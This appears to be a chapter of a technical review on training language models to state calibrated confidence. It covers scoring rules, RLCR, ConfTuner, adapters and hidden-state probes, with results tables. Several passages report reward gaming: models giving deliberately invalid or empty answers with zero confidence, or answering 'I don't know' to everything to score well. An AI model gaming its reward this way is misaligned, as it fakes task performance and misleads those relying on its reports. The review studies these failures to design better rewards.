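Kale's predictor is a separate tool and doesn't change the confidence the language model writes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applies the idea to the written number by replacing the confidence in a model's own reasoning traces with a probe's score, then fine-tuning the model on the edited traces.

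## Losses and rewards that make an accurate confidence the best answer

All of these methods need a precomputed confidence for the model to copy. Researchers can instead let the model choose its own confidence and score it against whether the answer was right. With a well-chosen scoring rule, the model scores best on average by stating its true chance of being right, even though nobody computes that chance.

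### Proper scoring rules

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, given everything the model can tell about it, and the model states confidence q. The Brier score charges (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. On average, the model pays

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the model can only reduce (q − p)², which is zero when q = p. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

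Other reasonable-looking penalties do not make an accurate confidence the best answer. If the penalty is the plain distance between q and the outcome, its average is p + (1 − 2p)q. This is linear in q, so stating either 0% or 100% minimizes the average penalty, unless p is exactly one half. For p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.48 for stating the accurate 60%.

The logarithmic score gives a loss of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is also proper, because the slope of the average loss, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p. Unlike the Brier score, which never exceeds 1, it has no upper limit, and a model that states 0% for an answer that turns out to be right receives an infinite loss.

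The ordinary fine-tuning loss is also a logarithmic score, but it scores tokens, not the numbers they stand for. Suppose the training labels are 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones, and the model can't distinguish between ten answers, six of which are right. Its loss is lowest when it gives "100" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.4. If it then writes the more probable token, it reports 100% confidence in all ten answers. The loss doesn't reward the model for writing "60", because it penalizes "60" as much as any other token that isn't the label.

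### A loss on the confidence tokens

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fixed this by charging each confidence token according to the number it stands for. The model answers a question and begins to state its confidence. At that point, the method takes the model's probabilities for the tokens 0 to 100, rescales them to sum to one, and computes

loss = Σ wᵢ · (c − i/100)²

where wᵢ is the probability of writing i, and c is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. After a wrong answer, probability on "90" is charged at 0.81 and probability on "10" at only 0.01. The sum is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its confidence from these probabilities, hence the name tokenized Brier score.

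This loss is proper by the same algebra as before. Writing i gives an average loss of (i/100 − p)² + p(1 − p), and the overall expected loss is a weighted average of these values. It is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest value, which belongs to the i for which i/100 is closest to p. In the example with six right answers out of ten, the model should therefore write 60 every time.

Training is fast because each question needs only one graded answer. Li and colleagues trained LoRA adapters of rank 8 on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which usually take several steps of reasoning to answer. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors, compared with two hours for SaySelf, an earlier method that samples 100 answers per question. They then tested three models on new HotpotQA questions and four other datasets.

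| | ECE on HotpotQA: before | ECE on HotpotQA: after | Average ECE, five datasets: before | Average ECE, five datasets: after | Average AUROC: before | Average AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |

Discrimination improved in all three models, but Qwen remained badly calibrated even on the kind of question it had trained on. The proof shows where the loss is lowest but doesn't guarantee that training will reach that point. Accuracy also fell slightly, with the Llama model losing between 0.4 and 4.4 percentage points on each of the five datasets.

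For comparison, Li and colleagues froze the Llama model and trained only a linear layer, initialized as a copy of the model's output layer, to read a confidence from the last hidden state. This reached an average AUROC of 0.656 and an ECE of 0.131, so most of the improvement didn't require changing how the network processes the question and answer. The loss can also train a model to rate another model's answers. A Llama model trained to rate GPT-4o's answers had an average ECE of 0.097 on them, while GPT-4o's own stated confidence had an ECE of 0.164.

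### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

ConfTuner scores only the confidence. Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the confidence together, but the usual reward for reasoning models ignores confidence, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this means a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance earns the same as an error. A model therefore loses no reward by guessing or by sounding sure.

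Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one −q², which is how Guo and colleagues (2026) write the same reward. Averaged over the two outcomes, the reward is

p² − (q − p)²

For p = 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average. Stating 95% earns 0.36 − 0.35², or about 0.24.

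With honest confidence, the average reward is p², so the model earns more by giving an answer that is more likely to be right. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 30%, the first earns 0.36 on average and the second 0.09. Damani and colleagues prove that the expected reward for any answer is highest at q = p, and that among answers with honest confidence it is highest for the one most likely to be right.

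The theorem needs proving because a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%. The reward for correctness has to outweigh that temptation. Let λ be the reward for a right answer, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be what the scoring rule charges for stating p when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The best average reward then changes with p at the rate

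λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

Answers that are more likely to be correct always have at least as high an expected reward if the bracketed term never exceeds λ. For the Brier score, this term is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is the smallest value that works. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no λ is large enough. The table compares the two scores for λ = 1 and a stated confidence equal to p.

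| Chance that the answer is right | Average reward with the Brier score | Average reward with the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, gets a higher reward on average than an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right. The attempt does better only when that chance is above about 65%.

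Damani and colleagues showed that a model can learn to exploit this flaw. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score, it got 34.4% right with an ECE of 0.02. This failure did not occur on HotpotQA, where the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and the Brier version 62.1%. The flaw does harm only if the model discovers it, which is harder when the task doesn't offer an answer that is known to be wrong.

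Removing the correctness reward altogether is worse. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. They could prevent this by applying the reward only to the text after the answer, because the model then can't improve its score by answering badly. The logarithmic score also avoids this problem under the same condition. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward based on the logarithmic score and separates confidence training from answer generation.

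### RLCR on questions and mathematics

For their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several replies to each question (here 32) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions had both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third had one and a third had neither, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

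The comparison model was trained the same way, but with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Its confidence came from one of four sources: its own statement, the probability of its answer tokens, a linear probe on its last layer, or a second 7-billion-parameter model trained as a classifier to predict whether the answer was right. The other six datasets in the table contain trivia, science, common-sense and mathematics questions.

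| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: AUROC | Other datasets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
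| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers there no better than the answer probability did, so the main gain on familiar questions was in calibration. On the other datasets, RLCR also had the best AUROC by a clear margin. When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the model trained with the ordinary reward gave a wrong name with 100% confidence, while the RLCR model gave a different wrong name with 25% confidence.

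RLCR's calibration varied widely between the datasets behind these averages. Its ECE was 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where it answered 91.3% of questions correctly and the ordinary reward's ECE was 0.09. With only 8.7% of answers wrong, overconfidence can't explain an error as large as 0.30, so the RLCR model must have been mostly underconfident. The model trained with the ordinary reward was almost certain of every answer, which suited this easy test. On SimpleQA's obscure questions, RLCR was right 12.1% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34. RLCR therefore seems to have kept some of the confidence levels that suited HotpotQA when questions were much easier or harder.

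Damani and colleagues also checked whether RLCR's confidences were consistent. If a model answers a question several times and only one answer can be right, its average confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 100%. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On other datasets they exceeded 100%, but by much less than the totals for the model trained with the ordinary reward.

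The written analysis contributed less than the reward did. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and the replies were less than half as long. Adding an analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. A reward that gave 0.5 for declining to answer was also much less effective than RLCR, with an ECE of 0.31. That reward teaches the model only whether its chance of being right is above one half.

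Results on mathematics were less favourable to RLCR. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR and the separate classifier both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, but the classifier's AUROC was 0.78 and RLCR's was 0.67. RLCR's analyses tended to be generic, so the researchers added a short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, using 500 solutions with critiques written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. This raised AUROC to 0.78 and lowered ECE to 0.08.

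RLCR's accuracy outside mathematics was 43.8% with the warm-up and 50.9% without it. Damani and colleagues read the replies and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from a formatting habit learned in mathematics training rather than from forgetting.

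RLCR also worked on other models, though less well. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with the ordinary reward. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, had an ECE of 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with the ordinary reward, and its AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58.

### Confidence values that the model never tries

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) offers an explanation for weak results of this kind. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes during training, so a model that never writes 30% can't learn that 30% would have earned a higher reward. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50%, and they gave wrong answers high confidence too.

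The paper makes this precise. Treat the confidence as a choice among fixed values, where πᵢ is the probability of choosing value i, uᵢ is its average reward and ū is the average reward over all choices. Training changes the model's preference for value i in proportion to

πᵢ · (uᵢ − ū)

A value that the model rarely writes therefore gets only a weak push, however good it is. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 95% in 99 out of 100 replies and 30% in the other. The push towards 30% is about 0.004. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. Training also works from samples, and almost three quarters of 32-reply groups would contain no reply that says 30%.

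ConfTuner's loss avoids the sampling problem because it uses the probability of every confidence token, whether or not the model writes it. But its gradient has the same form, so a model that is almost certain to write one number will still learn slowly. This may partly explain why ConfTuner did so little for Qwen2.5, though nobody has tested it.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning that trains the model to use the whole range of confidence values. The model answers each training question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is halfway between the share of right answers to that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. On a question with a 30% success rate, the target is 65% for right answers and 15% for wrong ones. The average target is still 30% (0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 15%), but the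 targets also train the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

In the raw data, 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%, so the method draws an equal number of examples for each target value. This balancing departs from the conditions under which the average target equals the true success rate, but a separate check found comparable calibration. The model learns a confidence for every answer but learns reasoning only from correct ones, so it is not trained to repeat its own mistakes.

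The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics benchmarks, the subject of the training data, and eight sets of general questions.

| | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | General questions: AUROC | General questions: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR only | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
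| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

The combination did best on every measure, and CalibSFT also improved AUROC and ECE for four other reinforcement learning methods. CalibSFT alone greatly improved calibration but worsened discrimination on general questions. The supervised round may mostly have taught the model to state lower confidence on unfamiliar questions, with reinforcement learning then teaching it which answers deserved lower confidence. With RLCR alone, AUROC on mathematics still rose from 0.719 to 0.824, so a narrow range of starting values seems to slow learning without preventing it.

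### Smoother targets and extra penalties

To avoid the noise in single right-or-wrong outcomes, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, based the reward on a probability computed in advance. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how widely the answers' meanings were spread, and used graded answers to convert the spread into a chance of being wrong. The conversion, known as Platt scaling, fits a curve σ(As + B) to the spread s. The model then saw a fixed answer and earned

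reward = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

where u is the chance of error that it stated and t is the computed target. The plain distance is less harmful here than in a reward based on outcomes, because the target is already a probability. If the model can't tell two groups of questions apart, though, this reward favours the median of their targets and not the mean.

Jenane and colleagues compared this reward with one based on the Brier score alone, using LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On trivia questions, ECE was 0.072 with the entropy-based reward and 0.157 with the Brier reward, while AUROC was 0.815 and 0.834, respectively. On GSM8K's word problems, ECE was 0.032 and 0.333, and AUROC was 0.667 and 0.669. The entropy-based reward improved calibration but not discrimination. Good calibration on one unfamiliar dataset could be partly luck, since a confidence level learned on trivia may happen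 to suit that dataset. Like output consistency, the entropy-based target can't reveal a misconception that the model repeats every time.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) keeps RLCR's reward and has the model report its confidence in its reasoning, r, as well as in its answer, q. It adds a penalty proportional to (q − r)² if the answer is right, so the two numbers should agree, and to r² if the answer is wrong. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.16 on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 0.20 for RLCR, and an accuracy of 47.3%, compared with 46.0%. AUROC was 0.54 with both methods. Qwen3-8B's ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.17 and its AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

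The extra penalties mean that the reward is no longer proper for q. If both have weight λ, the best confidence in the answer is

q = p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

which is below p whenever the outcome is uncertain. For p = 0.6 and λ = 0.5, it is 54%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a built-in tilt towards lower numbers, which helps a model that would otherwise be overconfident. An ablation by Lee and Lee complicates this account. With only the penalty for wrong answers, ECE was 0.15, slightly better than with both penalties. That penalty alone gives the model no direct reason to change q, because it can avoid the charge by setting r to zero. It may have worked indirectly, if a network that learns to write low numbers for its reasoning also starts to write lower ones for its answers.

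### Rewarding agreement with the model's own samples

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) reward a model mainly for stating how consistent its own answers are, whereas all the rewards above target the chance that the answer is right. Models do this poorly by default, and *MetaFaith* (2025) found that a general instruction to express uncertainty helps only slightly.

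In the new method, RLMF, the model states a confidence for every sentence, and the reward compares each number with how consistently the model's other samples support that sentence. Smaller terms in the reward cover accuracy, ordinary calibration and format. The model also has to predict how well it did, by estimating the share of its sentences, F, whose confidence was close to the sampled consistency. The accuracy of that prediction is

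Z = 1 − (F predicted − F actual)²

If a reply's confidence matches the samples better than its group's average, the method multiplies the part of its advantage that comes from this match by 1 + Z. Among these replies, training therefore gives more weight to those for which the model judged its own performance accurately.

Liu and colleagues measured the match between stated confidence and sampled consistency on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. They trained on 2,000 questions about little-known facts and tested on ten datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 0.60 before training, 0.77 with the same rewards but no self-judgment, and 0.84 with RLMF. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 0.54, 0.51 and 0.83. Without self-judgment, Qwen scored 0.75 on the kind of question it had trained on but only 0.20 on one of the other datasets, where RLMF scored 0.82. The effect of self-judgment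 is large for a factor that only varies between 1 and 2, and other groups have yet to reproduce it.

The reward measures internal uncertainty by sampling answers from the model being trained. The model could therefore improve its score by changing how consistent its answers are, as well as by describing their consistency better. The reward compares the stated number with other outputs, so it does not test whether that number depends on anything in the hidden states.

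## Adapters: which weights are trained and whose confidence results

Any of these losses can train different parts of a network. A probe leaves the network frozen, full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and the adapters used in many of the methods above lie in between.

### What an adapter can change

An adapter changes the network's hidden states, and so what every later layer works with, whereas a probe only reads them. In self-attention, the network multiplies each position's hidden state by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of earlier positions to decide how much weight each gets, then passes on a weighted mix of their values. An adapter on the query matrix can make the network use a word in the question that it would otherwise have ignored when stating its confidence, and one on the value matrix can change the information taken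 from that word.

This makes an adapter's success harder to interpret than a probe's, because the adapter may have brought out information the frozen network already held, or it may have added a new calculation.

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, put rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of LLaMA-13b, an open model with 13 billion weights. Each matrix is 5,120 × 5,120, so its adapter has 2 × 5,120 × 8 = 81,920 trainable numbers, while the matrix's own 26.2 million weights stay frozen. The model has 40 layers with two adapted matrices each, which makes about 6.6 million trainable numbers in total, or 0.05% of the model. Before training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so their product is zero and the adapted network is identical to the base network.

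### Frozen features against trained ones

Kapoor and colleagues ran the founding comparison of these options. They used six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, collected answers to questions from 16 datasets, and graded about 20,000 of them as right or wrong. They then trained three kinds of confidence estimate:

- **Probe:** a small neural network reads the last layer's hidden state after the frozen model has processed the question and a proposed answer.
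- **LoRA:** the same small network reads the hidden state, but training also adjusts rank-8 adapters inside the model.
- **LoRA + Prompt:** the adapted model reads a question asking whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The probability of "ii" is the confidence.

None of the three writes out a percentage, so the comparison is about how well a network can judge an answer, not how well it can state its confidence in text.

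Kapoor and colleagues tested on MMLU, which was not among the training datasets, using both its usual multiple-choice form and an open-ended form without the options. The probe alone beat methods that needed no training on multiple-choice questions, but good results on open-ended questions required adapters, and the worded question helped further. A probe trained on multiple-choice answers transferred poorly to open-ended ones, while LoRA + Prompt transferred well enough to beat a probe trained on open-ended answers.

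These results show that the adapters added something that the probe could not extract from the last layer. The frozen network may still have contained the information, because the last layer mainly serves to predict the next token and the probe might have extracted it more easily from a middle layer.

Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000, although larger sets kept giving small improvements. A thousand examples can't teach a model much about the 57 subjects in MMLU, so the adapters probably relied mostly on knowledge the model already had. That knowledge could be about the subjects as well as the model's own uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues also found that a trained model could judge other models' answers.

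Later work confirms the advantage of training the features, but the size of that advantage varies. In the ConfTuner experiments, training only an output layer on a frozen Llama model gave most of the improvement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) applied Kapoor's method to three newer Qwen2.5 models. ECE fell from between 0.61 and 0.80 to between 0.02 and 0.08, but AUROC rose by only 3 to 4 points, to between 0.64 and 0.71. The method corrected the models' general level of confidence much more than it improved their ability to pick out their errors. These results may understate the method if the models were asked whether they knew the answer without being shown it, as in the rest of that study.

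### Penalties for drifting from the base model

Training on right-or-wrong labels can push confidence towards the extremes. To limit this, Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the base model's token probabilities. If p is the base model's distribution over the next token and q is the adapted model's, the penalty is proportional to

½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2

where KL(p‖m) = Σ p ln(p/m), summed over the possible tokens. This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and never exceeds ln 2.

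Averaged over the six models, adding the penalty reduced ECE from 0.299 to 0.108, while AUROC changed only from 0.702 to 0.716. The adapters ranked answers about equally well with or without the penalty, which mainly kept their confidence closer to the actual accuracy of the answers.

Other ways of restraining adapters also reduce overconfidence in the probabilities models assign to their answers. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph averaged the predictions of five separately trained adapters, which usually improved both accuracy and ECE. Trojan and Gebala (2026), in *HypeLoRA*, lowered the ECE of a small text classifier by freezing the A matrices, but this also reduced accuracy somewhat. Such gains may not carry over to other subjects. C-LoRA, a method in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), had an ECE of 0.065 on the elementary science questions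 it was trained for and 0.303 on physics questions.

### Adapters that keep training during use

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, train adapters while the model is answering users' questions, without an answer key. Their method, SECL, uses P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. Models tend to assign a high P(True) to any answer they are shown, so SECL also computes P(True) for alternative answers and scores the original relative to them. If the original and four alternatives all have the same P(True), the score is 20%.

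SECL moves the stated confidence towards this score in small steps. For a stated confidence c and a score s, the target is

target = c + 0.5 · clip(s − c, −0.15, 0.15)

where "clip" limits the difference to 15 percentage points either way. If the model states 90% and the score is 30%, the target is 82.5%. The training loss is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the target. SECL computes the score with the adapter switched off, so the source of the targets doesn't change during training. This avoids the moving target that caused trouble when Zhang and colleagues matched confidence to token probabilities.

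To save computing time, SECL starts training only when a sudden change in the entropy of the model's output suggests a new kind of question. It then trains on the next 50 questions, skipping those where the two numbers already roughly agree. The table shows the results on 2,000 questions from four datasets, with the P(True) score for comparison.

| | ECE: before | ECE: SECL | ECE: P(True) score | AUROC: before | AUROC: SECL | AUROC: P(True) score |
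|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.141 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.154 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.675 |

Discrimination, measured by AUROC, got worse in three of the four models after training, and in all four it stayed well below that of the P(True) score they were trained on. For Llama 3.2 3B on TruthfulQA, ECE fell from 0.372 to 0.068, but the trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.454, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.818 for the P(True) score. The adapter seems to have learned roughly how confident to be on such questions without learning which answers to doubt. Hedna and colleagues take the lower ECE as a sign that the model has internalized the P(True) signal, but the low AUROC suggests that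 it hasn't.

SECL puts rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of the last four to eight layers, adding 0.3 to 1.0 million trainable parameters. The choice of layers made little difference in Llama 3.2 3B. ECE was 0.046 with adapters on the first four layers and 0.039 with adapters on the middle or last four, a difference about as large as the variation between random seeds in the main experiment. Adapting all 28 layers gave the best AUROC, 0.640, but the worst ECE, 0.058. The number of layers mattered more in the other two models tested, where using four layers instead of eight roughly doubled ECE.

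Adding a drift penalty to SECL helped little. A weak penalty lowered Llama's ECE from 0.050 to 0.044 but raised Gemma's from 0.056 to 0.127 and Phi's from 0.110 to 0.144. A penalty ten times as strong left all three models close to their ECE before training. SECL's steps are already small, so a penalty has little overfitting to prevent and may hold the stated confidence near its old, inflated value. Kapoor's result therefore doesn't mean that every method needs a drift penalty.

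### Training all the weights by evolution

Park and colleagues train every weight with a method called ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment). In each of 750 rounds, it makes 32 copies of the model and adds a little random noise to all the weights of each copy. Each copy answers a set of trivia questions and is asked separately, without seeing its answer, whether it knows the answer. It gets one point for a right answer and one point if its "Yes" or "No" matches whether it was right. The weights then move towards the copies that scored well:

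new weights = old weights + (α/32) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, Fᵢ is its standardized score and α sets the step size. The method needs no gradients, so one reward can cover two separate conversations with the model.

The main measure, d′, compares how often the model says "Yes", it knows the answer, for questions it gets right and for questions it gets wrong. It converts both shares to positions on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first, so 0 means the model says "Yes" equally often in both cases. Before training, the smallest Qwen2.5 model said "Yes" to 58% of the questions it got right and 50% of those it got wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.20. After training, it still said "Yes" to 58% of the questions it got right but to only 23% of those it got wrong, which raised d′ to 0.93.

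| | d′: before | d′: ESMA | AUROC: before | AUROC: ESMA | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: ESMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 50.4% | 60.7% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO can produce such gains without evolution. It raised d′ to 0.70 in the smallest model and 0.87 in the 3B model, though in the smallest it took over four times as much computing as evolution did.

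To test whether the model was merely recognizing familiar topics, Park and colleagues first taught the smallest model facts about invented events, then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia. On questions about the invented events, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. But the model had trained on half of the question-answer pairs and got about half of the questions right, so it could have done well by recognizing questions from its training, without checking whether it could recall the answers.

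When Park and colleagues applied only the largest 10% of the weight changes to the smallest model, d′ rose to 0.75, about three quarters of the full gain. These changes were spread fairly evenly across layers and component types. The researchers suggest that the model may have a specialized subnetwork for judging its own knowledge.

The evidence for such a subnetwork is weak. If the changes follow a bell curve, the largest tenth of them accounts for about 44% of their total squared size, so it would have a large effect even without special structure. A tenth of this model is about 150 million weights, more than a hundred times as many as SECL trains. Repeating the test on a model trained for an unrelated skill would show whether the concentration is related to self-knowledge.

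### Reporter or judge

In ESMA and SECL, the model uses the same trained weights to answer the question and to state its confidence, so it reports confidence in its own answers. In Kapoor's method, the base model answers and the adapted model only judges the result, so the adapted model doesn't need to be able to answer questions. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as using two separate models and say a single model would be preferable.

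A test of ESMA with a simpler reward shows why it matters which model the reports describe. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the match between the model's self-reports and its answers, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every question. Its accuracy fell almost to zero, so its reports that it didn't know the answer were nearly always true, but only because training had changed its answers to match. If the same weights were used only to judge the original model, which answered 43% of the questions correctly, the same reports would be wrong 43% of the time.

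A judge could also lose the ability to answer questions and still give well-calibrated confidence in the base model's answers. This is arguably still the model's report on itself, because nearly all the weights are shared and a network that can no longer produce an answer may still be able to read the internal states that led to it. The judge's inability to answer questions would then matter no more than a probe's.

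A network trained to judge answers may simply be grading text rather than reporting its own uncertainty. With an ordinary adapter, it rereads the question and answer using altered weights, so its hidden states are no longer those that produced the answer. If it gives the same confidence when another model wrote the answer, that confidence is hard to call a self-report.

*Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) partly meets this objection. Its adapter takes effect only from a short instruction placed after the answer. For everything before that instruction, it reuses the keys and values that the base model stored while answering. This is mainly for speed, since the network doesn't have to process the conversation again, but it also gives the judge access to the base model's own internal states. The adapter can't reshape those states to suit its task, which may be why it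 sometimes needs a higher rank than ordinary LoRA.

Even with access to the stored states, an activated adapter could fail to use the signs of uncertainty in them and base its confidence on the answer's content instead, just as a reporter could state a typical success rate for each kind of question.

One way to test whether confidence depends on the network's own knowledge is to change that knowledge while keeping the adapter fixed. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on early snapshots of a model's pretraining and moved them to later ones. They then looked at questions that one snapshot answered correctly and another did not. Confidence based only on the question's topic or difficulty would be the same for both snapshots.

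Even when they were well calibrated overall, adapters from earlier snapshots did worse on these questions than adapters trained on the later snapshots. Training one adapter on several snapshots at once helped. Adapters that performed equally well on one snapshot could behave very differently on others, so good calibration at one point in training doesn't show what an adapter relies on. Success on these questions would not prove self-knowledge, because one snapshot's answer is right and the other's is wrong, and a judge that knows the subject could tell them apart from the text alone.

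## The uncertainty signal in a network before training

Finding out what confidence training changes inside a network requires knowing what the network contained before that training. Three claims about this starting point are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the hidden states contain information about whether an answer is right, which a probe can establish. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information, which can be tested by changing the hidden states and observing the effect on the output. The third claim, which matters most here, is that the model's stated confidence expresses the information. A model can use the information to decline questions it is likely to get wrong, yet still write "95%" whenever it is asked for its confidence.

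### Two directions in Qwen2.5-7B

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for a correctness direction and a confidence direction in the same network. One prompt asked only for an answer, another asked only for a confidence from 0 to 100 without solving the problem, and a joint prompt asked for both. They took the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model wrote anything.

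To find the correctness direction, they had the model answer each question 50 times and fitted a probe to predict the share of right answers. They used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. At layer 21 of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at r = 0.80. The best R² on test questions was 0.55, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.74, so the correlation on new questions is probably a little below 0.80. A second probe predicted the stated confidence from hidden states under the confidence-only prompt, with a test R² of 0.85.

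Miao and Ungar compared the two weight vectors by their cosine:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Here it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model holds good information about its own accuracy but does not use it when it states its confidence. They describe the separation as consistent across the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, although they report cosines only for the Qwen base model.

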